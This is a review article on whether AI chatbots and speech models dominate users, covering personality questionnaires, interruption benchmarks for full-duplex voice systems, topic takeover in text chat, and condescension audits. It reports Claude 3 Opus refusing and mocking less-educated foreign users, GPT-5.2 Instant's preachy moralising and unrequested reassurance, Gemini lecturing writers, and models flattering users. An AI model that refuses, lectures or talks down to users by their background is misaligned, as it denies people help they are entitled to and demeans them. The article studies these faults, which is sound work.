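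As the batches grew from one statement to twenty, GPT-4's scores moved toward the desirable end of every trait, by 1.20 human standard deviations on average. A shift that size would take a person from the middle of the population to roughly the top eighth. Telling GPT-4 outright that it was taking a Big Five test produced a shift even with a single statement, about as large as the one from five statements at once. Reversing the wording of every statement cut the bias by about half, so a habit of agreeing with statements can't explain all of it.

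These models are now several generations old, but the direction of the shift still matters for measuring dominance. GPT-4's extraversion score rose from 3.00 to 3.74, or 0.89 human standard deviations, because people generally see extraversion as good. Few people admire support for inequality between groups, so the same bias should lower a model's social dominance orientation score, although Salecha and colleagues didn't test that scale. A model could therefore look more dominant on one questionnaire and less dominant on another without treating its users any differently.

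### Results from recent models

Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave seven questionnaires to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K2. Each model responded to all 157 statements five times in English and five times in Chinese. The researchers sent each statement in a separate conversation and let the models answer "N/A" if the statement had no stable counterpart for an AI.

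Most models scored low on both parts of SDO7, and the average across models was below the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale. Kimi-K2 scored highest on both. The two scores were among those that separated the models most clearly, and they changed relatively little when the researchers reworded the instructions.

However, both versions of the instructions named the questionnaire. Salecha and colleagues had seen GPT-4 change its answers to a single statement under that condition, so the low scores may partly reflect the models' ability to identify a decent answer. Comparing the two wordings can't rule this out. Shao and colleagues attribute the models' shared profile to alignment training and don't take it as evidence of a human-like personality.

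Extraversion is closer to dominance in conversation, but models often wouldn't rate themselves on it. After up to five attempts, 24.9% of the extraversion statements in the Big Five questionnaire still had no usable answer, compared with less than 3.4% for either part of SDO7. That is understandable, since a chatbot can say whether it supports equality, but statements such as being "the life of the party" describe social experiences it hasn't had. The models' extraversion scores overlapped more with those of 603,322 people than their scores on any other Big Five trait did. This is hard to interpret because the averages cover only the statements that a model answered, and the share of missing answers across all seven questionnaires ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

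Different questionnaires may also partly measure the same thing. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, gave 45 questionnaires, including SDO7, to 50 models. The single score that best summarised how the models differed accounted for 47.1% of the variance across all the questionnaires. Scores ranged from −10.34 to 8.05, and models from the same developer could be far apart. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, while GPT-5.4 Pro had the lowest score.

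To find out what this score meant, the researchers had three people rate 300 of the statements without seeing the models' answers. Models with high scores tended to agree more with statements about inner life, such as feelings and bodily sensations, and less with statements that make a person look good. These two properties and four others explained only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly statements were related to the score. Still, if one model rates itself as more assertive than another, the difference may come from a general answering habit that affects dozens of questionnaires.

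### Do the answers match behaviour?

A biased questionnaire would still be useful if the models that scored higher also behaved more dominantly. Contreras (2026) tested a similar link between self-reports and behavior in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*. Questionnaires written for humans might fail only because they ask about parties and feelings, so Contreras wrote 300 new items about things chatbots do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of the 25 models answered every item 30 times.

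The answers formed five groups, two of which bear on dominance. "Deference" meant staying within the request and withholding judgement, and "boldness" meant being original, confident and opinionated. Contreras then collected the models' replies to 20 ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample for the same qualities.

The models' own deference scores correlated at −0.10 with the human ratings, and their boldness scores at 0.10. Unreliable measures make any correlation look smaller than it is, so Contreras corrected for this:

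corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of questionnaire × reliability of ratings)

The corrected correlation is −0.10 / √(0.97 × 0.31), or about −0.18, for deference and 0.14 for boldness. A model's description of itself as deferential or bold therefore barely predicted how people would see it.

With only 25 models, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% interval for boldness runs from −0.33 to 0.47, so a moderate link is still possible. The deference result is weaker evidence, because people and LLM judges barely agreed about which models were deferential (0.25, against 0.55 for boldness). A questionnaire is unlikely to predict ratings that observers don't agree on.

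LLM judges may also make a questionnaire look more valid than it is. On a broader scale of how helpful and engaged a model is, the models' answers correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. Researchers who validate a dominance questionnaire should therefore include human raters.

Questions about a specific behaviour sometimes predict it better than questions about broad traits do. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models what they intended to do in a particular task and then gave them the task. For sycophancy, intentions and behaviour correlated at 0.47 in the same conversation but at −0.07 in separate conversations. The researchers conclude that asking the questions had influenced the behaviour they were meant to predict. For honesty, measured by how well a model's confidence held up, the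 correlation was 0.67 in the same conversation and 0.53 in separate ones, so self-reports can still predict some behaviour. Big Five answers predicted neither sycophancy nor honesty, even within one conversation.

A test of dominance could easily run into the same problem. A model that has just rated itself as a good listener may act less dominant for the next few turns, and a researcher who saw this would think the questionnaire worked. Asking the questions in one conversation and observing the behaviour in another avoids this.

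Telling a model to adopt a personality can also change its questionnaire answers without changing its behaviour much. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, told models to take on an agreeable character. The models then rated themselves as much more agreeable, but they were hardly more likely to change their answer to a moral dilemma when a user disagreed. A company that tells its assistant to be "humble" and checks the result with a questionnaire could be similarly misled.

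### Scoring behaviour instead

*MTI* (Jeong, 2026) proposes the Model Temperament Index, which scores models mainly on what they do in set situations. A questionnaire of fifty statements can fit into a single request, while the full index takes about 193 runs per model. Jeong argues that the extra runs are worthwhile because models' self-descriptions diverge from their behaviour. The evidence for this divergence comes from earlier research, because Jeong didn't give the study's ten models a personality questionnaire for comparison. Two parts of the index still use models' self-ratings.

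The index has four axes. The table shows what each one measures and how Llama 3.1 8B scored on it as a base model and after instruction tuning, a form of post-training.

| Axis | What it measures | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactivity | How much answers change when the wording or setting changes | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| Compliance | How often the model gives up its opinion under pressure | 0.00 | 0.50 |
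| Sociality | How much it attends to feelings and the relationship without being told to | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Resilience | How well its answers hold up under overload, contradictions and false premises | 0.54 | 0.95 |

Compliance is the axis nearest to deference. In one scenario, the tester asks whether people are more productive at home or in an office, then disagrees with the answer for five turns. The tester begins with polite disagreement, then appeals to authority, and finally questions whether the model understands the topic. A script checks whether the model has changed its position. Gemma 2 reversed its position in every scenario, while Qwen3 never did.

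None of the four axes measures dominance. A model that keeps its opinion through all five turns gets the same compliance score whether it is courteous or scornful. Sociality is closer to warmth, since the script mostly counts words such as "support" and "understand". On the circumplex, the index covers warmth and something like submission, but not the dominant pole.

The two columns of scores compare only one pair of models, so they are limited evidence that post-training makes models more compliant. Three of the other tuned models in the study never gave up an opinion, just like the Llama base model. If Jeong had compared one of those three with its own base model, compliance might not have risen.

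The base model's score of zero is also hard to interpret, because a model that only continues text may never have taken a clear position to abandon. Jeong similarly suggests that the model got a perfect score on resisting false premises because it wasn't cooperative enough to engage with them.

Han and colleagues gave personality questionnaires to six pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned models rated themselves about half a standard deviation more agreeable than the base models, and their extraversion scores didn't differ significantly. But assertiveness is only one part of extraversion, so it could have changed without a significant change in the total. The models' behaviour may also have changed in ways the questionnaires didn't capture.

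### Using a questionnaire score

Questionnaires are useful for detecting changes in a model. Shao and colleagues trained a program to identify which of their nine models had produced a set of answers, and it was right about 84% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. With answers this consistent, a developer can repeat a questionnaire after an update to see whether the model describes itself differently. SDO7 also shows whether a model will endorse inequality between groups when asked, which matters if users consult the model about politics.

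A questionnaire score can't establish how a model treats people. If an updated model rates itself as less assertive, the developer has a reason to check whether it now gives fewer orders or lets users choose the topic more often. That check requires conversations with users, or at least realistic simulations of them, and raters who haven't seen the model's questionnaire answers.

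## Do models interrupt users or take over the conversation?

Speech is the best place to look for interruption, because a text chatbot can't talk over anyone. Older voice assistants wait for the user to stop, transcribe the words, write a reply and read it aloud. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it can start talking before the user has finished, and the user can interrupt its answer.

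*An LLM Is All You Need* (Chen, He et al., 2026) describes a full-duplex system that makes a choice every 80 milliseconds. While it is silent, it can only stay silent or take the floor. While it is talking, it can add a word, pause or give up the floor. Moshi, an open model that many studies use for comparison, predicts both speakers' audio moment by moment. Its turn-taking emerges from those predictions, without a separate step for these choices.

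### What the speech benchmarks count

Many tests build on Full-Duplex-Bench, which appeared in 2025. Its first version covers four situations: the user pauses in mid-sentence, talks at length, finishes, or interrupts the model. The main measure is the takeover rate:

takeover rate = samples in which the model takes the turn / all samples

A high rate is good when the user has finished or has interrupted with a new request, but bad when the user has only paused.

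*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) tests how a model handles speech that overlaps with its own. This may be an interruption, an "mm-hm", the user talking to somebody else, or voices in the background. The benchmark records whether the model answers the new speech or resumes what it was saying, and how quickly it stops. Version 2 adds an automated examiner that talks with the model over several turns, and version 3 uses recordings of real people who hesitate and correct themselves. *MTR-DuplexBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends the same measures to conversations of ten rounds.

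Chen and colleagues collected published results for the first version, in which Moshi took the turn in 98% of the pauses. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime did so in 1% of the synthetic pauses and 12% of the recorded ones. These figures depend a good deal on the set-up. Chen and colleagues list Freeze-Omni, another open model, at 64% on the synthetic pauses, while *D2* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the equivalent of 31% for the same model and test.

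In *InteractionBench*, He, Xu and colleagues (2026) provide the best comparison of newer commercial systems. They played the same synthetic voice to each system in August and September 2026. The pauses lasted 1.5 seconds, and each percentage below comes from 28 to 30 trials.

| System | Speaks during the user's pause | Yields when interrupted | Loses its thread when the user says "OK" or "mm-hm" |
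|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live | 23% | 100% | 3% |
| GPT-Realtime 2.1 | 13% | 97% | 50% |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 54% | 100% | 17% |
| PersonaPlex | 21% | 100% | 23% |
| Freeze-Omni | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| Moshi | 61% | 57% | 30% |

A domineering speaker would probably interrupt often and then keep talking. Only Moshi does badly on both counts, and it often talks over the user's question with a greeting. Gemini interrupts at half the pauses but always gives way.

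The last column shows the opposite fault, stopping for someone who wasn't trying to take a turn. *Semantic-Aware Interruption Detection in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Xia, Mu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with recordings of real conversations, and Freeze-Omni had a false-stop rate of 67% in English.

GPT-Live's good score for pauses is largely due to a slow connection. He et al. timed every system from the user's end, where GPT-Live's speech arrived about 1.5 seconds late. By that measure it spoke in seven of the 30 pauses, but by its own server's clock it had started speaking in 28. Sometimes it used the pause to correct the user's grammar ("You don't need a comma"), although the user hadn't asked. The researchers had instructed the model to correct grammar on request, which may have made it more willing to speak up. They couldn't adjust the timings for GPT-Realtime or Gemini, whose servers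 don't report the time.

### What TurnBench changes

Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (*TURNBENCH*, 2026) object that each benchmark defines interruptions differently. They take their definition from conversation analysis, as West and Zimmerman did for people. They count speech as an interruption if it takes the floor in the middle of another speaker's turn, so a "mm-hm" doesn't count, however long it lasts.

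The definition of an interruption matters because people often start speaking before the other person finishes. Jiang and colleagues recorded 30 hours of conversation between voice actors. Even in smooth handovers, the next speaker typically began 0.15 seconds before the previous one finished. InteractionBench fails a model that starts more than 0.05 seconds early, a standard that many smooth handovers between people would not meet.

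Three annotators labelled each stretch of speech, separating competitive interruptions from cooperative ones. A test of dominance needs this distinction, since much overlapping speech between people is friendly. But Jiang and colleagues merge the two kinds when they score systems, because no public system they could compare predicts which kind an interruption is. They also don't yet have a way to score interruptions by full-duplex models, so they tested Gemini 3.1 Live and Moshi only on detecting the end of a turn.

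In that test, Gemini spoke during just 2% of the pauses within a turn, compared with 54% in InteractionBench. The length of the pauses probably explains much of the difference. Half of the pauses within the actors' turns lasted about 0.5 seconds or less, while Gemini typically took 1.2 seconds to reply. If a short pause triggered a reply, the actor would usually have resumed speaking before the reply began. TurnBench doesn't count replies that start then, although a user would still have heard them as interruptions.

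### Timing faults

All these benchmarks treat interruption as a timing error. Xia and colleagues measure errors in seconds, so if a model keeps talking after a user interrupts, the penalty is how long it keeps talking. Three seconds of unwanted speech gets the same penalty whether the user wanted to change the music or report a fire.

Timing seems to explain most of the interruptions in these tests. He and colleagues also tested a simple system that treats half a second of silence as the end of a turn. It spoke during every 1.5-second pause. Its language model played no part in deciding when to speak, so these interruptions aren't evidence of how polite the model is.

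How often a model processes new audio can also have a large effect. Chang and colleagues trained several versions of one full-duplex model with different processing intervals. The version that processed audio every 80 milliseconds took the turn in 79% of pauses, compared with 38% for the version that processed it about once a second. A second model they converted in the same way showed no such trend, so slower updates don't always help.

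Training on human conversation can also make a model interrupt more without teaching it anything about rank. *Full-duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (2026) compares versions of a model trained with and without a large collection of telephone calls. The calls made the model quicker to respond but worse at waiting through pauses. The researchers think it learned to react to silence instead of waiting for the user to complete a thought.

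Some models have the reverse problem and keep talking when they should stop. In Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5, Gemini resumed its own answer after 55% of interruptions and Amazon's Sonic after 71%. Both took more than two seconds to stop. But they also kept going through nearly every "mm-hm", as a good speaker would. GPT-4o stopped within about a quarter of a second for both interruptions and "mm-hm"s. The simplest explanation is that these systems differed in how easily any voice could stop them. These were 2025 systems, and the newer Gemini in the table above yielded every time.

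### Evidence that would point to dominance

Interruption would be evidence of dominance if it varied with who the user is or what they say, for example if a model cut off hesitant users more than confident ones. Continuing to talk after detecting that the user wanted to speak would also be evidence of dominance. A few studies come close to testing these possibilities.

*Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) tested whether systems adapt their timing to the user. The study gave eleven systems a profile of each speaker's habits, such as how long they usually pause, and then swapped it for the profile of someone with opposite habits. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, people's response timing differed by 0.23 between the two kinds of speaker, but no system's timing changed by more than 0.024. The systems seem to time their responses much the same way for everyone,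 which is inconsiderate towards slow speakers but isn't a sign of dominance.

The best system, gpt-realtime-2, had an overall timing score of 0.47, compared with 0.86 for people. Its score was 0.07 lower with speakers of Indian English than with North Americans, and the gaps by age and gender were smaller. People did about equally well with every group. However, the score combines replies that come too early, come too late or run too long, so it doesn't show whether the system interrupted speakers of Indian English more. If it did, trouble with the accent would be a more likely cause than sensitivity to status.

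*Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed* (Peng, Nuchged and colleagues, 2026) tested whether what a user says affects when a model starts speaking. The researchers wrote 40 monologues and varied one remark in each, making it neutral, false, a question to the model or a mention of something dangerous. The speaker then continued without a noticeable pause. PersonaPlex, a model based on Moshi, started speaking after 10% of the neutral remarks, 34% of the questions and 7% of the false claims. Adding 1.5 seconds of silence after a neutral remark raised the rate to 83%. Asking the model beforehand to interrupt if the speaker was wrong made little difference.

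In a separate trial, the speaker paused for ten seconds after making the false claim. PersonaPlex almost always replied, but it challenged the claim in only 15% of its replies. Someone trying to show off superior knowledge would probably have corrected more of the mistakes.

PersonaPlex spoke up after 22% of the remarks in which the speaker was struggling to remember a word, about twice its rate after neutral remarks. Moshi showed almost no such effect. PersonaPlex's result could look like taking advantage of weakness, but people who are searching for a word often welcome help. However, when it was PersonaPlex's turn to speak, it supplied the missing word in only 36% of its replies, so it often didn't give that help.

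Peng and colleagues tested only open models, and GPT-Live's remark about the comma suggests that commercial ones may respond more to content. The speakers in Peng's study never claimed to be experts or apologised for taking up time, and such remarks would test dominance better than false facts do. *FLEXI* (2025), which tests whether models interrupt during emergencies, similarly found that open systems interrupted more often than a commercial one, mainly because they misjudged turns rather than because they detected an emergency.

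The remaining possibility is that a model detects an interruption and keeps talking, as a person does when they say "let me finish." *How Should LLMs Listen While Speaking?* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which two versions of a model failed to stop when interrupted. One version mixes the user's speech into the same stream as its own. It often became incoherent and seemed to blend the user's words into its answer. The other version, which keeps the user's speech separate, usually continued its original answer as if nothing had happened.

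The second version sounds more domineering, but the difference comes from how the researchers connected the audio. They also didn't check whether either version had detected the interruption before carrying on. Developers also partly choose how long a model talks over a user. Lu and colleagues trained their model to yield after 0.32 to 0.96 seconds. Interrupted human actors in TurnBench kept talking for longer, with a median of 1.48 seconds.

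None of these studies varies the user's apparent status to see whether the number of interruptions changes. None shows that a model recognised an interruption and then refused to yield. The speech results therefore show that some models are annoying to talk to, but they aren't yet evidence of dominance.

### Taking over in text chat

A chatbot can take over a written conversation too. Suppose Priya asks a chatbot to check the spelling of an email to her landlord. It corrects two spellings, tells her to take a firmer tone, and ends with "What will you do if he refuses?" She replies that the tone is fine and asks how to attach a photo. The chatbot explains, then mentions the tone again. Over the whole conversation, Priya writes 60 words and the chatbot writes 240.

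Researchers could count four things in this exchange:

| Behaviour | Measure | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Doing most of the talking | The model's words / all words | The user wanted a detailed answer |
| Unrequested advice | Replies with advice outside the request / all replies | The advice prevents a serious mistake |
| Setting the next topic | Replies that end with a question on a new topic / all replies | The model needs the answer in order to help |
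| Returning to a dropped topic | Dropped topics that the model raises again / all dropped topics | The new request depends on the old topic |

The chatbot wrote 240 of the 300 words in the first exchange, a share of 0.80, but word share is the weakest of the four measures. Priya can skim a long answer and still write whatever she likes. She also came for information, so the chatbot would have written more than she did even if it had kept to the spelling. Talking time is also a weak sign of dominance between two people.

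Reply length also depends on instructions that the user never sees. Chen and colleagues told their voice system to keep every reply to one or two sentences. Deleting such an instruction could raise the model's share of the words without changing how it treats people in any other way.

A long response is stronger evidence of taking over the conversation when the situation calls for a very short one. Shamsaie and Modarressi found that models typically talked for 8.4 seconds where a person would say something like "mm-hm", which took 1.1 seconds. The equivalent in text is a long answer to a user who has asked for one sentence. Researchers could ask for brevity partway through a conversation and count how many turns, if any, the model complies for.

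Unrequested advice is closer to dominance, because it replaces the user's idea of what needs fixing with the model's. It is also harder to count, since telling Priya to be firmer goes beyond her request, but so would warning her that she had included her bank password, which she would appreciate. Broad ratings probably won't settle such cases, because people and LLM judges agreed so little about deference in Contreras's study. Raters may agree more if they see the request next to a single piece of advice and judge whether the user would have wanted it.

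A model that ends its reply with a question can leave the user in control or take over the conversation. "Shall I shorten it?" leaves the decision to the user, whereas "What will you do if he refuses?" moves the user on to a dispute they hadn't raised. Counting question marks would not distinguish between them. Recording how often users take up the new topic helps, although they may do so because the question was a good one. Evaluators should separately count questions and appeals that discourage people from leaving, because these are a form of pressure.

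Returning to a dropped topic is the best evidence of the four, since the user has said what they want and the model acts against it. But the model may have lost track of what the user said. In a study by He and colleagues, users changed their plans during spoken conversations of more than twenty turns and later asked about them. The three commercial systems answered between 67% and 88% of the questions correctly. If a chatbot returns to the tone of Priya's email, researchers could copy the conversation up to that point and ask the model which topics she has closed. If it names the tone but keeps bringing it up in the original conversation, forgetting is no longer a good explanation.

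## Do models talk down to users?

A chatbot can stay on the user's topic and still talk down to them, for example by explaining something they plainly know or by telling them to calm down. Replies like these rarely contain an insult, so researchers can't find them by searching for rude words.

### How researchers label condescension

Wang and Potts (2019), in *TalkDown*, argue that condescension arises when a speaker presumes to have higher status than the listener and the listener disagrees. A remark that sounds friendly between friends may therefore sound condescending from a customer to a shop assistant.

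Wang and Potts searched Reddit for replies that quoted part of an earlier comment and used a word such as "condescending". Crowd workers then checked whether each reply called the quoted passage condescending. They agreed moderately well (a kappa of 0.59), and 65.2% of the 4,992 labelled replies did. This method draws on people who were in the conversation and knew its setting, but it misses condescension that nobody complained about.

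Wang and Potts then trained BERT, a 2018 language model that researchers often adapt for labelling text, to recognise the condescending passages. They scored it with F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms. In a test with twenty harmless passages for every condescending one, BERT scored 0.650 with only the quoted passage and 0.684 with the text before it as well. Context helped less than their theory would suggest, but it consisted only of the earlier part of the same comment, so BERT still had no information about who the two people were.

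The other main dataset, *Don't Patronize Me!* (Pérez-Almendros, Espinosa-Anke and Schockaert, 2020), contains 10,637 paragraphs that use words such as "refugee", "homeless" or "disabled", taken from news stories in twenty countries. Annotators looked for pity or a superior attitude, even where the writer meant well. They sorted what they found into seven categories, including the "shallow solution", where the writer presents a small act of charity as the answer to a deep problem, and the "authority voice", where the writer tells a group what is good for them.

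Two annotators labelled every paragraph, but they agreed with a kappa of only 0.41. Excluding the paragraphs that either of them had found borderline raised it to 0.61. In the end, 995 paragraphs, or about 9%, counted as condescending.

These paragraphs are about vulnerable people but usually address somebody else, while a chatbot talks to the person concerned. A program trained on them may learn to spot appeals for donations but not a reply that begins "As I already explained". The dataset also leaves out openly offensive language, so it would exclude outright mockery of a user. Of the seven categories, the authority voice is closest to a chatbot's advice, and the annotators agreed least on it.

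Xiang, Wang and Cortés Lemos (2026), in *Patronizing and Condescending Language Detection in English and Mandarin*, trained a version of BERT on the newspaper data. It found about half of the condescending paragraphs (a recall of 0.495), and 56.5% of the paragraphs it flagged were condescending (the precision). The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.565 × 0.495 / (0.565 + 0.495) ≈ 0.53

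The *TalkDown* scores look better partly because they average results for condescending and harmless passages, and harmless ones are easier to classify. BERT is very small by current standards, so a large model might do much better. The two main audits of condescension in chatbots used human readers instead of a classifier.

### Users who seem less educated

Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the much smaller Llama 3 8B, all from 2024. They asked the models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with a short biography before each question. One biography described Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston. Another described Jimmy, who grew up in a small Texas town without "much schoolin'". A third described Alexei, who lives in a Russian village,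 likes fishing and old cars, and writes broken English.

The researchers counted a reply as a refusal if it didn't endorse any of the answers. The table shows the percentage of questions each model refused.

| User | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.95 |
| Educated American | 3.32 | 0.05 | 1.16 |
| Less educated American | 3.01 | 0.02 | 1.55 |
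| Educated foreigner | 3.77 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Less educated foreigner | 10.9 | 0.03 | 1.83 |

Claude's refusals rose only for users who were both foreign and less educated. When Poole-Dayan and her colleagues read the refusals, they found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.74% of Claude's responses to less educated users, compared with less than 1% for highly educated users and for the other two models.

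It would be easy to take 43.74% as a share of all Claude's replies to less educated users. But the paper describes a count among refusals, and so does the university's own article, MIT News' *Study*. If the share was the same for less educated foreigners as for less educated users in general, condescending refusals made up this proportion of all replies to them:

0.109 × 0.4374 ≈ 0.048

That is about one reply in 21, compared with fewer than one in 2,600 for educated foreigners by the same calculation. The overall rate is much lower than the headline figure, but the difference between the two groups is still very large.

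The true rate of condescension may be somewhat higher. One of the condescending replies in the appendix to Poole-Dayan and colleagues' 2024 version begins with the correct answer, "A bar graph, Alexei". This wasn't a refusal by the researchers' definition, so a count of refusals could miss other replies like it.

In some examples, the model clearly treats the user as less able. When Alexei asked on which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that this had nothing to do with fishing, cars or village life, and suggested a subject "more in line with your interests and experiences". Claude answered the same question correctly for other users, so the refusal depended on who was asking.

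In other examples, Claude imitates the user. Asked what a monkey would learn in a human household, it began, "I tink da monkey gonna learn ta interact wit da humans". Most people would feel mocked by this. But in some of these replies Claude seems to be playing the person in the biography, as when it answers a question about investing with "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters." The prompt was only a biography followed by a question, and it didn't specify whether the biography described the user or a character to play. The 43.74% therefore probably includes both condescending replies and clumsy impersonations, which the researchers don't count separately.

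The biographies are another weakness. GPT-4 wrote most of them in response to requests for somebody "very uneducated" who "speaks poor English". Poole-Dayan and colleagues concede that such portraits can be caricatures. They also tested biographies adapted from those of real doctoral students and found no systematic difference in performance. But those students were all highly educated, so this comparison can't show whether the caricatures caused the condescension.

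Few people introduce themselves at such length before asking a question, but a chatbot with a memory feature can collect similar facts over many conversations and may have them available when it answers. The audit shows that a leading model of 2024 could talk down to people because of such facts. GPT-4's results show that this was avoidable even then.

### Users who write in other varieties of English

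In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024) collected real letters, social media posts and text messages in ten varieties of English and had GPT-3.5 reply to them. The varieties were standard American English, standard British English and eight others, including Indian, Jamaican, Nigerian, Scottish and Singaporean English. Native speakers of each variety rated the replies from 1 to 5 on nine qualities.

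On average, raters found replies to the eight non-standard varieties of English 15% more condescending, 25% more demeaning and 19% more stereotyping than replies to the two standard ones. The 15% is the difference between average ratings, not the share of replies that were condescending. For example, if replies to the standard varieties averaged 2.0 for condescension, replies to the others would average 2.3. The gap in condescension appeared for all eight varieties and was especially large for Jamaican and Singaporean English.

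Each variety had its own raters, so some of the gap could come from groups using the scale differently. But the raters weren't harsher about everything, because they rated replies to varieties other than standard American as about 10% more respectful. Wang and Potts point out that condescension is usually not openly negative and may include insincere praise, so a reply could be both respectful in form and condescending.

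The 15% figure applies only to GPT-3.5. Fleisig and colleagues tested GPT-4 only with an instruction to match the style of the message. Its replies were about as condescending as those of GPT-3.5 with the same instruction, but showed 18% more stereotyping. One Singaporean rater called the "super exaggerated Singlish" in a reply "slightly cringeworthy". Without the instruction, GPT-3.5 kept only 2% of the distinctive features of Jamaican English in its replies, compared with 78% for American English. A model can't reliably avoid talking down to users by either imitating or ignoring their dialect.

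### Newer models

*Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025), a later study, gave models the same tasks written in the styles of different invented people. Across several models, scores fell by up to 25% for people with less than a high-school education. This suggests that Claude 3 Opus isn't the only model that treats users unequally by education, but lower scores don't necessarily mean that the models were condescending.

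Wang, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models in Academic Library Reference Services*, found less to worry about. They had six models answer emails to a university library and varied the sender's name and position. The models didn't treat people differently by race or ethnicity, and only one showed slight stereotyping of women. The emails were well-written requests to a professional service, so they contained little to suggest that the sender was uneducated.

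*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tests how models respond to factual errors in a user's question. One result suggests that when models objected to an error, they may have contradicted novices outright more often than experts. This isn't condescension in itself, since a beginner may need a clear correction, but it would be if the model softened the same correction for an expert only because of the expert's title.

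None of these studies counts condescending replies, so they don't show whether models from 2025 and 2026 would still mock Alexei or steer him back to fishing.

### What models infer about their users

Models may treat people differently even without a biography. In *Artificial Impressions*, Deas and McKeown (2025) had three small open models write messages from users with given traits, such as "friendly and meticulous" or "caring, unintelligent". They then gave each message back to the model and asked for its impression of the writer.

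When asked "What is your impression of me?", the models matched the original traits only 48% to 57% of the time, close to chance, because they strongly favoured "warm" and "competent". They did better when asked about the author of a text, judging warmth correctly up to 81% of the time.

Deas and McKeown also trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. The best probes distinguished messages from competent and incompetent users with 75% to 85% accuracy, and were slightly more accurate for warmth. The activations therefore contained information about the user that did not appear in the models' polite answers. These impressions of competence and warmth also predicted the quality of the models' replies and how much they hedged.

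The messages from "unintelligent" users could be full of spelling mistakes, so the probes may partly have detected spelling. And detecting signs that a user is inexperienced isn't condescending unless it leads to worse treatment. But asking a model to assess a user is clearly a poor way to find out whether it will talk down to them. Researchers would learn more by sending the same request with and without spelling mistakes and comparing the replies.

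### Lecturing and tone policing

A model can also talk down to users by giving moral lessons they didn't ask for (moralising) or by correcting the emotion or style of their words (tone policing). Both imply that the user needs guidance.

Li, Qu and Chang (2026), in *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, looked at whether a model talks down to users during creative writing. They held 24 sessions with Gemini 3 Flash, each on a different combination of form and subject, such as a folktale about a serial killer or a poem about making breakfast. In each session they used prepared remarks to provoke certain faults. To provoke moralising, they asked for a hero who realises "that lying was the only way to save the day". To provoke tone policing, they asked the model to rewrite a character's dialogue in slang.

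The three researchers labelled the replies themselves and used the majority label. They found moralising in six of the 24 sessions (25.0%) and tone policing in five (20.8%). They agreed fairly well about tone policing (a kappa of 0.63) but less about moralising (0.45). Since the remarks were meant to provoke these faults, the rates in ordinary writing sessions may be lower. The majority also judged the model sycophantic in 22 sessions, so it could evidently both flatter and lecture the same writer.

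Oddly, five of the six cases of moralising came from the harmless subjects, such as breakfast, and one from the dark ones. Li and colleagues suggest that the model wrote more cautiously and briefly about dark subjects, which left less room for moral comment. But with so few sessions, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time.

When users describe their own conduct, models may criticise too little. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compared seven models' independent evaluations of an action with their replies to the user who had done it. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Models that had judged the action wrong often omitted that judgment from their replies. A model might therefore criticise a lie told by a fictional hero but not one told by a user, though no single study has tested both.

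### What developers say about tone

Condescension is largely incompatible with developers' stated aims. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, lists empowering users as one of its goals. About four months later, the company admitted that one of its models had been irritating people.

*GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's announcement of a new default model for ChatGPT, reported that users had found the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes "overly cautious or preachy". The older model could also sound "overbearing" or make unwarranted assumptions about what users intended or felt. OpenAI promised fewer "moralizing preambles" and fewer phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath."

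The announcement includes replies from both models. When a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant begins by assuring them they aren't broken. The user hadn't suggested they were, so the reassurance treats them as more fragile than they had seemed. It resembles the pity that Pérez-Almendros and colleagues labelled in newspapers, where a writer's sympathy also places the writer above the other person.

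GPT-5.3 Instant drops that opening, but its answer still tells the user that they "might not be the problem" and that their situation is "Not a personal failure." The change looks like a partial improvement. OpenAI chose the examples itself, and it gives percentages for the reduction in factual errors but none for tone. The announcement is good evidence that users noticed the problem, but weak evidence about how often it occurred or how much the new model reduced it.

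### Adapting to the user's level

Some of what researchers call condescension may just be good teaching. Good teachers use simpler words with a beginner and skip the basics with an expert, and a chatbot that gave everyone the same answer would be worse.

Answering different people differently isn't enough to show that a model is condescending. Wang, Bradley and colleagues discuss communication accommodation theory, which describes how people adjust their speech to a listener, either moving closer to the listener's style or keeping a professional distance. The models in their study changed their formality and vocabulary with the sender's position at the university, which the researchers judged to be normal professional behaviour.

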